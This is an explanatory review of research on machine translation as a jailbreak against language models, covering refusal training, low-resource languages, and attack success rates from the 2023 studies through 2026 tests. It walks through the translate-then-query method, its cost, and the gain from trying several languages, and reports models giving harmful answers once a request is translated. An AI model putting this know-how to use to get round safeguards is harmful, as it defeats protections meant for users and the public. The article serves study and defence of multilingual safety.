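# Machine translation as a way round the safety training of language models

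## How refusal training works and where translation enters

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train these models to answer questions and follow instructions, but also to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. They teach refusal mostly with English examples, but the models can also read and write many other languages, some well and some badly. A user whose request is refused in English can therefore translate it with a translation program, submit the translation to the model, and translate the answer back. Researchers have studied this translate-then-query attack since 2023. They disagree about how often it still works and, to some extent, about what the tests measure.

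### How a model learns to refuse

A model learns language in pretraining. It predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with a fully public recipe, reports using 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text.

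Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests while turning it from a text predictor into an assistant. They usually begin with supervised tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. If a request is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better than the other, and trains the model to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) describe the usual scorer for safety as a second model used in place of human judgement. Before release, staff try to provoke harmful answers, and developers train the model not to give the ones they find.

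Safety training takes far less data than pretraining. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a paper on detecting unsafe reasoning, lists two open safety datasets, WildGuardMix with 92,000 examples and BeaverTails with over 330,000. Even at a generous thousand tokens per example, BeaverTails would be less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the text used to train Olmo 3. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, notes that most models are released without any account of their alignment data, so it is harder to establish what commercial developers use. The published methods focus heavily on English, according to Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues' review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

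### Why refusal can lag behind ability

If a model is pretrained on millions of pages of Swahili but never trained on a refusal in Swahili, whether it declines a harmful request in that language depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language appears in another. This transfer isn't guaranteed, because the model may have learned to decline harmful requests in general, or something narrower that also fits the English examples.

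In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named the general problem mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. If a request is in a form that the model can handle but that is very different from the safety data, the model may answer it. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial text encoding and only listed translation among their further examples. They noted developers' claims that safety training generalised across languages, but took their own result as a reason for caution about how far it did. They also argued that larger models would not fix the mismatch and might make it worse, because larger models gain more abilities that safety training has to cover.

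Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, applied the same reasoning to languages. They argued that models get their multilingual ability in pretraining and that the later safety stage does not properly regulate it. Safety training data can be very thin in some languages. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French and found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

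Still, this is a hypothesis about why the attack succeeds. Yong and colleagues classed their results on OpenAI's GPT-4 as mismatched generalisation, but they acknowledged that they had shown how the attack gets past the safeguards and not why, since OpenAI keeps the model's training data private. It is also unclear why GPT-4 rejected 99% of harmful requests in Italian, the same as in English. Refusal may have carried over from English, or OpenAI may have had Italian safety data as well.

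Not all models show the mismatch. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave several open models 200 harmful requests in English and in translation, across 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 gave harmful answers to none of the English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Qwen3.5 gave them to at most 0.5% of requests in either case, and Llama 3.3 gave them more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

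### Low-resource languages

Researchers mostly expect the mismatch to be widest in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training models. Studies differ on which languages count as low-resource, and two criteria are common.

One way to classify languages as high- or low-resource is by their share of web text. Common Crawl, an organisation whose archive of web pages goes into the training data of most large models, publishes the percentage of its pages in each language. Deng and colleagues called a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) uses the same cut-off and gives shares of 0.0095% for Afrikaans and for Kiswahili (Swahili), 0.0011% for isiZulu and 0.0007% for isiXhosa.

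The percentages are less precise than they look. Common Crawl assigns each page a main language using a detector that recognises 160 languages, so languages outside that set have no measured share. Common Crawl also acknowledges that its collection is biased towards English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish at 6.0%, but it counts sites, not text. Developers can also choose a mix of languages that differs from the web's. According to *Apertus 1.5*, roughly 40% of the pretraining data for the first Apertus model was in languages other than English.

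The other criterion comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts 2,485 languages into six classes. The paper measures plain text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, which people have annotated for a particular task, by the number of entries in two research catalogues.

| Class | Name | Data available | Examples | Languages |
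|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian | 222 |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Plain text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 |
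| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 |

Neither criterion has much to do with how many people speak a language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), a study of whether refusal has the same internal signature in every language, lists Yoruba, with about 47 million speakers, in class 2 and Polish, with 40 million, in class 4. It also lists Tajik, with 8.4 million speakers, in class 1 and Belarusian, with 5.1 million, in class 3. Bengali falls below the 0.1% line that Deng and colleagues use, although they cite a figure of about 285 million native speakers.

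The criteria also conflict. Yong and colleagues grouped the classes into bands, with 0 to 2 as low-resource, 3 as mid-resource, and 4 and 5 as high-resource. Bengali is mid-resource under this scheme, and so is Afrikaans, a class 3 "Rising Star" that is low-resource by web share. Swahili is also low-resource by web share, but Onuoha and colleagues treat it as mid-resource because a developer would find noticeably more datasets for it than for Hausa. Two studies that report averages for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover quite different languages, and a gap between their averages need not reflect any difference between the models.

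### The round trip, stage by stage

A translate-then-query attack succeeds only if the request keeps its meaning when translated into the other language, the model understands it and answers instead of refusing, and the answer keeps its meaning when translated back.

Machine translation of a request into another language is least reliable for the languages with the least data, where refusal is also supposed to be weakest. Marx and Dunaiski checked their machine translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals. On a scale of word overlap where 1 means identical wording, Afrikaans averaged 0.67 and isiXhosa 0.48. Deng and colleagues avoided the problem in their main test by having native speakers translate the requests and a separate group check a sample. That gives a cleaner measurement of the model, but an attacker who relies on a translation program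 has no such help.

For the attack to work, the model must also understand the translated request, which here means only that it can produce an answer on the topic. In the tests by Yong and colleagues, about two thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and in Guarani were neither harmful nor refusals. Often the model just named the language or translated the request into English. Sometimes it misread a word, taking a computer script for a theatre script.

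A model's inability to write fluently in a language can pass for safety. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) ran a standard set of test requests on a Llama model in six languages. Some requests were for copyrighted song lyrics, which the model reproduced in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. Gaikwad excluded those requests from the results because they measured capability, not safety.

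Safety training is meant to control the refusal stage. A model may refuse in a different language from the request. GPT-4, for example, turned down one request in Guarani with a stock sentence in English. Many commercial services also run filters around the model, and someone testing from outside cannot always tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request.

The quality of the translation back into English matters more to an attacker than to a researcher. Deng and colleagues machine-translated the models' answers into English before labelling them, reasoning that one can tell whether an answer is harmful without a high-quality translation. That seems right for labelling, but someone who wants to act on the answer needs a translation that preserves the details.

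The attack's success rate is *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*, where *a* is the share of requests that survive translation into the other language, *b* is the share of those that the model understands, *c* is the share of those that it answers rather than refuses, and *d* is the share of those answers that remain usable after translation back. Only *c* measures the effect of refusal training. For example, if translation is perfect, the attack succeeds 10% of the time both against a model that understands one request in ten and refuses none, and against a model that understands every request and refuses nine in ten.

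### Counting successes

Studies report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Most follow Wei and colleagues in sorting answers into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear outcomes. Yong and colleagues count only on-topic harmful answers as successes. They classify answers stating that the model does not know the language as refusals, so some lack of ability is recorded as safety.

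Other studies count every answer that is not a refusal, and this choice can change a result substantially. Ivanova reports both measures for harmful requests in Belarusian put to one Qwen model. The model failed to refuse 24% of them, but the attack success rate was 16%. Wei and colleagues' scheme also does not assess the accuracy or quality of answers, so a high rate shows that refusal failed but not how much the answers helped the user.

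The judge is the person or model that assigns the labels. Yong and colleagues used people, as did Marx and Dunaiski, but people are slow and expensive, so many studies use another language model. Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of human annotators on a small set of requests in 30 languages. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. That is good agreement, but it was measured for one judge reading answers in English translation, and it may not hold for a weaker judge reading a language it handles badly. In Gaikwad's test, an unsafe rate of 24% for one group of Yoruba requests rests on six answers that a small classifier labelled and no Yoruba speaker checked.

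Researchers differ on how serious the problem is. Neuwinger and colleagues, like Yong and colleagues before them, hold that refusal learned mainly in English carries over unevenly to other languages, so translation remains an easy route to misuse. Marx and Dunaiski found that translating a single request no longer regularly gets past recent commercial models, which would make plain translation largely a problem of the past. Gaikwad argues that a test can find only the harms its makers thought to list, so English test sets, even when translated, miss dangers particular to other languages and places.

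## The case that translation gets round safety training

The view that translation remains an easy route to misuse rests on the patchy transfer of refusal from English and on the low price of machine translation. Lemofouet and colleagues state without qualification that the transfer is unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body that large AI developers set up, is more guarded. It describes "emerging evidence" that safety training can degrade in other languages, particularly lower-resource ones. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

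Machine translation costs very little. Yong and colleagues noted that in 2023 Google charged two US cents per 1,000 characters and covered 77 low-resource languages. At that price, translating a 100-character request into Zulu and a 2,000-character answer back into English costs about four cents. The attacker does not need to know Zulu or how the model works internally.

A developer also has to make the model refuse harmful requests in every language it understands, because an attacker can try several languages and needs only one where the model complies. A model can therefore have a fairly low failure rate in each language and still be easy to get round.

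### The first tests, in October 2023

Three groups of researchers published tests of the idea in October 2023. Later studies still reuse their test sets and quote their numbers, so it matters what those numbers measure.

Yong and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard English test set, and used Google Translate to put them into 12 languages, four in each of their three resource bands. They submitted the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, set to always choose the most probable wording. In English, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of the 520 requests, or under 1%.

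| Languages | Attack success rate in each | In at least one of the four | Expected if the four were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53%, Scots Gaelic 43%, Hmong 29%, Guarani 16% | 79% | 84% |
| Mid-resource | Bengali 13%, Thai 10%, Hebrew 7%, Ukrainian 2% | 22% | 29% |
| High-resource | Hindi 7%, Arabic 4%, Mandarin 3%, Italian under 1% | 11% | 13% |

The 79% is the best-known number in this field, and it is easy to misread. It is the share of requests for which GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, and the average of the four was 35%. Lemofouet and colleagues compare the 79% with a figure of under 15% for high-resource languages, but that figure is an upper limit for single languages. The like-for-like comparison is 79% against 11% when the languages in each group are combined,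 or 35% against 3% for the average single language.

Trying an attack in several languages quickly raises its chance of success. If it works with probability *p* in each of *n* languages, independently of the others, it works in at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With four languages at 30% each, that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

Languages are not independent, since a model that refuses a request in Zulu is more likely to refuse it in Scots Gaelic too. The last column of the table, calculated from the single-language rates, shows what the combined rates would be if they were independent. For the low-resource languages this is 84%, but the actual rate was 79% because of the overlap. If the four languages had failed on the same requests, the combined rate would have been no higher than Zulu's 53%.

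The combined rate is probably the right one to quote for a determined attacker, who can try four languages and keep the useful answer, but it is the wrong one for a Zulu speaker who asks once. It also overstates how well translation works in Yong and colleagues' comparison with four other known attacks, the best of which succeeded 56% of the time in a single attempt and gave more detailed answers. Zulu alone, at 53%, was about as effective as that attack.

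GPT-4's results in Hmong also support the case. It refused fewer than 5% of the requests, and most of its answers were unclear, neither harmful nor refusals. Excluding unclear answers, 86% of the remainder were harmful in Hmong and 76% in Zulu, compared with 14% in Bengali and 1% in English. Bad translation or the model's poor grasp of Hmong did more than refusals to limit harmful answers. A model with better Hmong might have given more of them, unless its refusals had improved as well. This is only a rough guide, because Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether bad translation or weak comprehension produced the unclear answers.

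The rates describe one model in 2023. The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, so the company has known about the problem since then.

### People who are not attacking

Deng and colleagues pointed out that a person who asks in their own language can get past a model's safeguards without meaning to. They called this the unintentional scenario. In their intentional scenario, an attacker also adds an English instruction written to override refusal. Only the unintentional scenario tests translation alone, although the researchers meant it to represent ordinary users.

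"Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models" first tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with 15 requests in 30 languages. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. These rates are unusually high because the requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and were designed to get past safeguards. The main test used MultiJail, a new set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated into nine languages, three in each resource class. GPT-4 labelled the answers.

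| Model and scenario | English | Average of nine other languages | Any of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, request alone | under 1% | 10% | 45% |
| GPT-4, request alone | under 1% | 6% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, with added instruction | 72% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-4, with added instruction | 28% | 41% | 79% |

The 79% in the last row matches the figure from Yong and colleagues only by coincidence. It depends on an added instruction that already produced harmful answers to 28% of the English requests. In that scenario, translation raised the average rate by 12 points for GPT-4 and 9 for ChatGPT, so the added instruction accounted for most of the harmful answers. GPT-4's 27% with the request alone is the right figure to compare with the earlier 79%.

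The figure is so much lower partly because of the choice of languages. The low-resource languages in MultiJail are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 10% of requests in them on average, compared with 4% in the high-resource languages. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource, and the two studies got similar results for it, with 12.7% of requests succeeding in one and 13.3% in the other. Both tested the same version of GPT-4, but they used different requests, and one used human translators while the other used Google Translate. Their agreement is good evidence that the Bengali gap was real and that machine translation did not create it. MultiJail has faults of its own, though, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces some outlying results to severe mistranslations.

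The MultiJail results also show that trying more languages has limited benefit. If failures in the nine languages had been independent, an average rate of 6% would have given a combined rate of at least 42%, but Deng and colleagues found 27%. The three low-resource languages alone reached 23%, and the other six added only four percentage points. Adding a language helps an attacker when the model fails in that language on requests it refused in the others, which evidently happened rarely in Italian or Korean.

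For ordinary users, the rate of unsafe answers in a single language matters more. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28% of the Bengali requests, compared with 0.6% of the English ones. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages. Some of the requests in MultiJail concern self-harm, and a person who sends one may be in danger rather than trying to get round safety training.

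The third study, *All Languages Matter* (2023), widened the range of problems by introducing XSafety, a test set that covers 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages. Lemofouet and colleagues give its size as 28,000 items, an average of 200 for each problem in each language. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that four widely used models tested on XSafety all had a higher rate of unsafe responses in the other languages than in English.

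XSafety supports a somewhat different claim from the other two studies: models were less safe outside English, but only some of the difference bears on refusal training. The hardest category was commonsense safety, in which nothing in the text is openly violent and the model has to know that some action would physically hurt someone. A model that fails here may refuse harmful requests as reliably as it does in English, but know less or reason less well in the other language. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* attributes part of ChatGPT's gap to common sense that carried over poorly from English.

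### Why the gap might last

OpenAI or any other developer could in principle have closed the gap after 2023 by training on refusals in more languages. Those who doubt that this has happened point to the concentration of safety research on English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an earlier review of nearly 300 publications on language model safety, which found a persistent and growing gap in research between English and other languages. Even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. Researchers rarely studied other languages individually, and more often included them in broad multilingual tests.

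This neglect could prolong the gap, because developers fix the failures that somebody finds, and few people are looking for failures in Hausa or Guarani. But paper counts are indirect evidence, since most developers do not describe their own safety data.

Governments have started to test models' safeguards in different languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with bodies from Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom, several other countries and the European Union. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test for five kinds of harm. Ten is far fewer than the 77 low-resource languages that Google's translation service already covered in 2023.

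The gap may also last because, as Wei and colleagues argued, models keep gaining abilities that safety training then has to cover. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which models were both less safe and worse at following instructions in low-resource languages. If developers improve only how well models follow instructions in those languages, the weaker safety becomes more dangerous. But better language ability may also help a model recognise harmful requests and refuse them. Supporting the argument from growing ability therefore requires evidence from newer models.

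### Later tests on other models

Several groups have since found the same pattern in other models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four models that anyone can download on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of the English requests but only 7% of the Somali ones. The refusal rate fell from 83% in English to 5% in Somali for Aya-23-8B, and from 96% to 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B. It fell least for Gemma-2-9B, from 100% to 60%. With 100 requests, each percentage is uncertain by up to about ten points, which is much smaller than any of these drops.

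Ivanova found an equally wide range within a single model. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, about a quarter in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Compliance in four of these languages rises in the order that the classes of Joshi and colleagues would predict: English (class 5), Belarusian (3), Yoruba (2) and Tajik (1). *Minionese*, a test set covering 18 languages in four resource tiers, includes requests that models reliably refuse in English but answer harmfully in other languages.

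A model that does not refuse a harmful request may still fail to give a harmful answer, because it may not understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin on six models, and measured how often each model gave a harmful answer and how well it understood the requests. The attack success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, as expected if translation gets round safety training. But Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and Aya 101's was 35 points lower. Aya 101 scored only 0.28 out of 1 for comprehension in Yoruba. The study attributes both drops to poor comprehension rather than better safety.

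The result for Llama 3.1 8B can be reconciled with the Somali test, in which the same model stopped refusing almost entirely. The languages differ, but both results make sense if the model neither refuses nor gives useful answers in a language it barely understands. An attacker would then gain little from the lack of refusals. A sharp drop in refusals is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a rise in harmful answers like GPT-4o Mini's.

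A "safe" label can also partly reflect a lack of ability when the other language is in a web page that the model reads. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in English together with a page either in English or in translation, then examined the answers that a judge had scored as safe. Among closed-weight models, whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) the developer keeps private, true refusals made up 49% of these safe answers with English pages and 43% with translated ones. The models mentioned difficulty with the language in 9% of the answers with translated pages. The shift is small, and mid-sized models of 27 to 31 billion parameters did not show it.

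Some models' refusals transfer well to other languages. In the Yoruba and Pidgin study, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had slightly lower attack success rates in both languages than in English, which the study attributes to safety training that generalises better than that of the other five models. Qwen3.5 also had near-zero rates in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues. These exceptions show that English safety training can transfer, but they are compatible with the claim that it does not do so reliably.

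### The conditional bypass rate

The broadest recent evidence comes from Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, a test of ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It measures translation's own contribution more directly than the earlier studies do, by counting only those requests that a model answered safely in English. Among them, the conditional bypass rate is the share that the model answered unsafely in another language:

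conditional bypass rate = (requests safe in English and unsafe in translation) ÷ (requests safe in English)

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 requests safely in English, but answers 27 of those 90 unsafely in translation. The conditional bypass rate is 27 ÷ 90, or 30%. This rate excludes the other ten requests because the model answered them unsafely in English, so an attacker had no need to translate them. If the model also answers seven of those ten unsafely in translation, the ordinary unsafe rate is 10% in English and 34% in translation. One could then report the same answers as an unsafe rate of 34%, a rise of 24 points or a bypass rate of 30%, but only the bypass rate measures how often translation turned a safe answer into an unsafe one.

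Migone reports mean conditional bypass rates of 21.9% for the most resistant of the ten models and 44.4% for the least. Even the most resistant model therefore gave unsafe answers, in an average low-resource language, to more than a fifth of the requests it had handled safely in English. An attacker who tries several languages should succeed more often. If success in each language were independent, trying four would raise these rates to 63% and 90%, but the overlap found in the 2023 studies suggests that the true figures would be lower.

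The risk was concentrated in certain language families, in broadly the same order for every model, but the paper cautions that this order is hard to separate from the effects of translation degeneracy, the breakdown of machine translation into garbled text. All the models received the same translations, so if those into one language family were worse, every model may have behaved oddly in those languages for that reason. Poor translation can't as easily explain the differences between models, which Migone found persisted under every control.

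The model rankings also call for caution. Nine of the ten models changed rank when the paper switched between three ways of conditioning on English safety, even though the models' answers stayed the same. In an invented example, Model A answers 60 requests safely in English, and 12 of them become unsafe in translation, a rate of 20%. Model B answers the same 60 safely plus 35 harder ones, and 27 of its 95 become unsafe, a rate of 28%, so Model A looks better. But if only nine of Model B's 27 failures are among the 60 requests that both models handled, its rate on those is 15%, and Model B looks better. Its overall rate is higher because it refused more requests in English to begin with. The range of 21.9% to 44.4% is therefore more reliable as a description of the whole group than as a guide to choosing a model.

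A conditional rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model might answer the same borderline request safely once and unsafely the next time, even in English. If it answered unsafely 10% of the time in every language, the conditional bypass rate would be 10% even though translation had no effect. Errors by the judge can inflate the rate in the same way. Neither seems likely to fully explain rates of 20% to 40%, but either could contribute to them.

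Migone is a vice-president of research at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The company presents the findings as a reason for developers to treat multilingual safety as core infrastructure (Welo Data, 2026). Its earlier report, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), describes what appears to be the same study, with ten models and 79 languages. *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual, names David Harper, a data scientist at the company, as lead author of that earlier report.

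According to Welo Data, the researchers drew prompts from existing test sets, including AdvBench and MultiJail, and translated them with commercial software, while people checked samples. An automated grader then labelled more than 210,000 answers, which works out at about 266 prompts for each model in each language. The company reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but gives no figure.

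The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, which are spoken mainly in Africa, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds are the ratio of unsafe to safe answers, so if a model's unsafe rate were 25% in the Indo-European languages, it would be about 35% to 39% in the African ones. Word order, the only grammatical feature the researchers tested, made no meaningful difference. Welo Data takes this to mean that the gap varies with the amount of data available, which is plausible, though the caution about garbled translations applies here too.

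The same account shows that a small gap between languages can be a bad sign. In the most affected models, the unsafe rate was 20 to 25 points higher in the low-resource languages than in English. In another group of models, the difference was less than six points, but their unsafe rates were high in every language, including English.

The most resistant of these ten models had a bypass rate above 20%, which is still puzzling given that Neuwinger and colleagues found almost no harmful answers from Qwen3.5 in 59 languages. The kinds of request may explain some of the difference. Welo Data's test includes medical advice and misinformation, and its prompts include controversial as well as plainly harmful ones. A model with a poor command of a language may give bad medical advice in it, and a grader may rightly call that unsafe even though there was nothing the model should have refused.

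The age of the models may also matter. If the October 2026 paper analyses the same answers that Welo Data described in December 2025, none of those answers came from a model released in 2026.

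## The case that plain translation no longer works on leading models

The opposing view is that developers have largely closed the gap that researchers found in 2023, and that the attacks that still work also work in English. Marx and Dunaiski, computer scientists at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, reached roughly this conclusion in May 2026 after testing seven commercial models in four African languages.

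The view is plausible partly because OpenAI has known about the problem since 2023, and other developers could read the same papers. Developers could also respond with existing methods, by adding refusals in more languages to their training data. An attacker whose method already works in English would gain nothing from translation and would risk garbling both the request and the answer. Some models also do worse in English, as Llama 3.3 did in tests by Neuwinger and colleagues and 22 of 61 model configurations did in a wider comparison.

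### Single translated requests

Marx and Dunaiski tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. They translated the MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa with Google Translate. They then translated each request back into English and scored its match with the original in three ways, ranging from word overlap to closeness of meaning. They kept a request only if all three scores were more than one standard deviation above the average for its language. This left 47 of MultiJail's 315 requests.

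This filter favours the attacker, because it keeps only the best-translated seventh of the requests. Garbled text is therefore a weaker explanation for the models' good results than it would be with unfiltered translations. The filter can still miss errors, because a word that the program leaves in English is unchanged after the round trip, although no Zulu speaker would have written it.

Marx and Dunaiski read and labelled every answer themselves. Six of the seven models gave harmful answers to no more than 10% of the requests in any language. The seventh, DeepSeek-V3, did so for 17.4% of requests in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language clearly affected whether an answer was harmful, harmless or unrelated to the request. But when they compared harmful answers with all the others, the effect of language was no longer statistically significant. Differences that large would arise by chance about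 9% of the time if language had no effect. Translation seems to have changed how often the models gave unrelated answers more than how often they gave harmful ones.

But with only 47 requests, the test could easily miss a real effect. DeepSeek's 17.4% comes from eight requests, and its true rate could be between about 9% and 31%. A model that gave no harmful answers could still have a true rate of around 6%. All seven models also had their lowest rate in English, which would be unlikely if language had no influence.

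A 10% rate is also less reassuring against someone who tries several languages. With four languages at 10% each, the combined rate could approach 34%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

By May 2026 all seven models were at least a year old and their developers had released stronger ones. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about the leading models of 2026, although they show that several popular models had reached low rates before then.

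### How far the rates have fallen

Marx and Dunaiski found harmful response rates of 13% or less. They compare these with a 2023 rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, which they cite from the study by Deng and colleagues, and infer that safeguards have improved. If 83.49% were the rate for plain translation, the fall would be large.

Deng and colleagues measured that rate in their intentional scenario, with the added instruction that also worked on most of the English requests, so it is not the rate for plain translation. When they sent the Swahili requests alone, the rate was 7.9% for ChatGPT and 6.3% for GPT-4. Compared with these figures, the 2026 test shows no fall. DeepSeek's 13.0% in Swahili is higher than either.

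Swahili was never much of a weak spot on this set of requests. GPT-4 gave safe answers to 92% of the Swahili requests in 2023, and only 1.6% of its answers were unrelated or incoherent, so poor comprehension can't explain most of the safe answers. ChatGPT did worse in Thai (18.1% harmful), which has far more web text than Swahili.

The Zulu results are better evidence of a real decline. Like Marx and Dunaiski, Yong and colleagues used Google Translate and human labels, and in 2023 they got harmful answers from GPT-4 to 53% of their Zulu requests. Six of the seven later models gave harmful answers to 10% or fewer of the Zulu requests, and the seventh, DeepSeek, had a third of GPT-4's rate. The requests came from different test sets, which could explain part of the drop. But GPT-4 did about equally badly on both sets in Bengali, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it.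 The rate therefore seems to have fallen since 2023 in at least one language, but by much less than the comparison with 83.49% suggests.

### Conversations that work in English too

Marx and Dunaiski also tested conversations of several messages from a public collection of 537, of which 55 remained after the translation filter. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in a harmful answer, first when a program sent the prepared messages and then when people conducted the conversations themselves.

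| Language | Program, lowest to highest model | Program, average of seven models | People, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% to 83.6% | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% to 78.2% | 69% | 89% |
| Swahili | 41.8% to 70.9% | 62% | 63% |
| Zulu | 21.8% to 58.2% | 49% | 62% |
| Xhosa | 21.8% to 58.2% | 46% | 58% |

When a program sent the messages, the conversations succeeded more often in English than in any translation. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, where 52.7% succeeded in English and 60.0% in Afrikaans, a difference of only four conversations out of 55. The higher success rate in English is the best support for the claim that the remaining weakness isn't about language, and it means developers have to stop these conversations in English first.

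However, the comparison favours English. People had written every conversation in the collection in English, and each had already got past some model's safeguards, so translation could make the attacks less effective but not more. A collection of attacks that had first succeeded in Zulu might have produced the opposite order. The test is therefore convincing evidence that models are vulnerable to attacks in English, but weaker evidence that translation adds nothing.

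Newer models also remain weaker in conversations than on single requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports tests on requests and conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single requests, but its responses were appropriate throughout in only 69% of conversations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an answer can be inappropriate without being harmful. Still, they suggest that by 2026 the length of a conversation was a bigger problem than single-request tests indicate, with or without translation.

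### What better translation would do

In the automated conversations, success rates rose with translation quality. Afrikaans had the best translations and the highest rate after English, followed by Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Models also gave more unrelated or nonsensical answers in Zulu and Xhosa. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that bad translation, not stronger safeguards, kept the rates down in those two languages. But the amount of web text in each language falls in almost the same order, so the models' poor command of Zulu and Xhosa would explain the pattern equally well.

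In a test of the effect of translation, three native speakers of each language, or one for Swahili, corrected the machine translation of the opening message and then continued the conversation with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. Success rose by about 12 points in Xhosa, 13 in Zulu and 20 in Afrikaans.

This result supports the view that the models had no special safeguards in African languages to overcome. But if garbled text kept the automated rates down, it may also partly explain the low rates for single requests, and those rates could rise as translation programs improve.

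The experiment cannot settle this, because success also rose by 15 points in English, where no translation was involved. People can react to what a model writes, unlike a program working through prepared messages. If that advantage adds 15 points in every language, it more than accounts for the gains in Zulu and Xhosa, and better translation would explain only about five points of the gain in Afrikaans.

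The two tests also differ in other ways. The automated percentages average all seven models, including the resistant Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the native speakers did not test. The speakers also judged their own conversations. Their success rates ranged from 29% to 79% among the three who worked in Zulu, and one speaker can move a three-person average by more than the 13 points at issue. A cleaner test would have a program send the same prepared messages twice, once translated by machine and once by a native speaker.

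Deng and colleagues ran such a comparison for single requests in 2023. They replaced the native speakers' versions of the MultiJail requests with machine translations and tested ChatGPT again. The average rate of harmful answers across the nine languages rose from 10.2% to 11.2%, which could be due to chance. Bad translation evidently gave ChatGPT little protection in those languages, but most of them have far more text available than Zulu or Xhosa, and machine translation handles them better.

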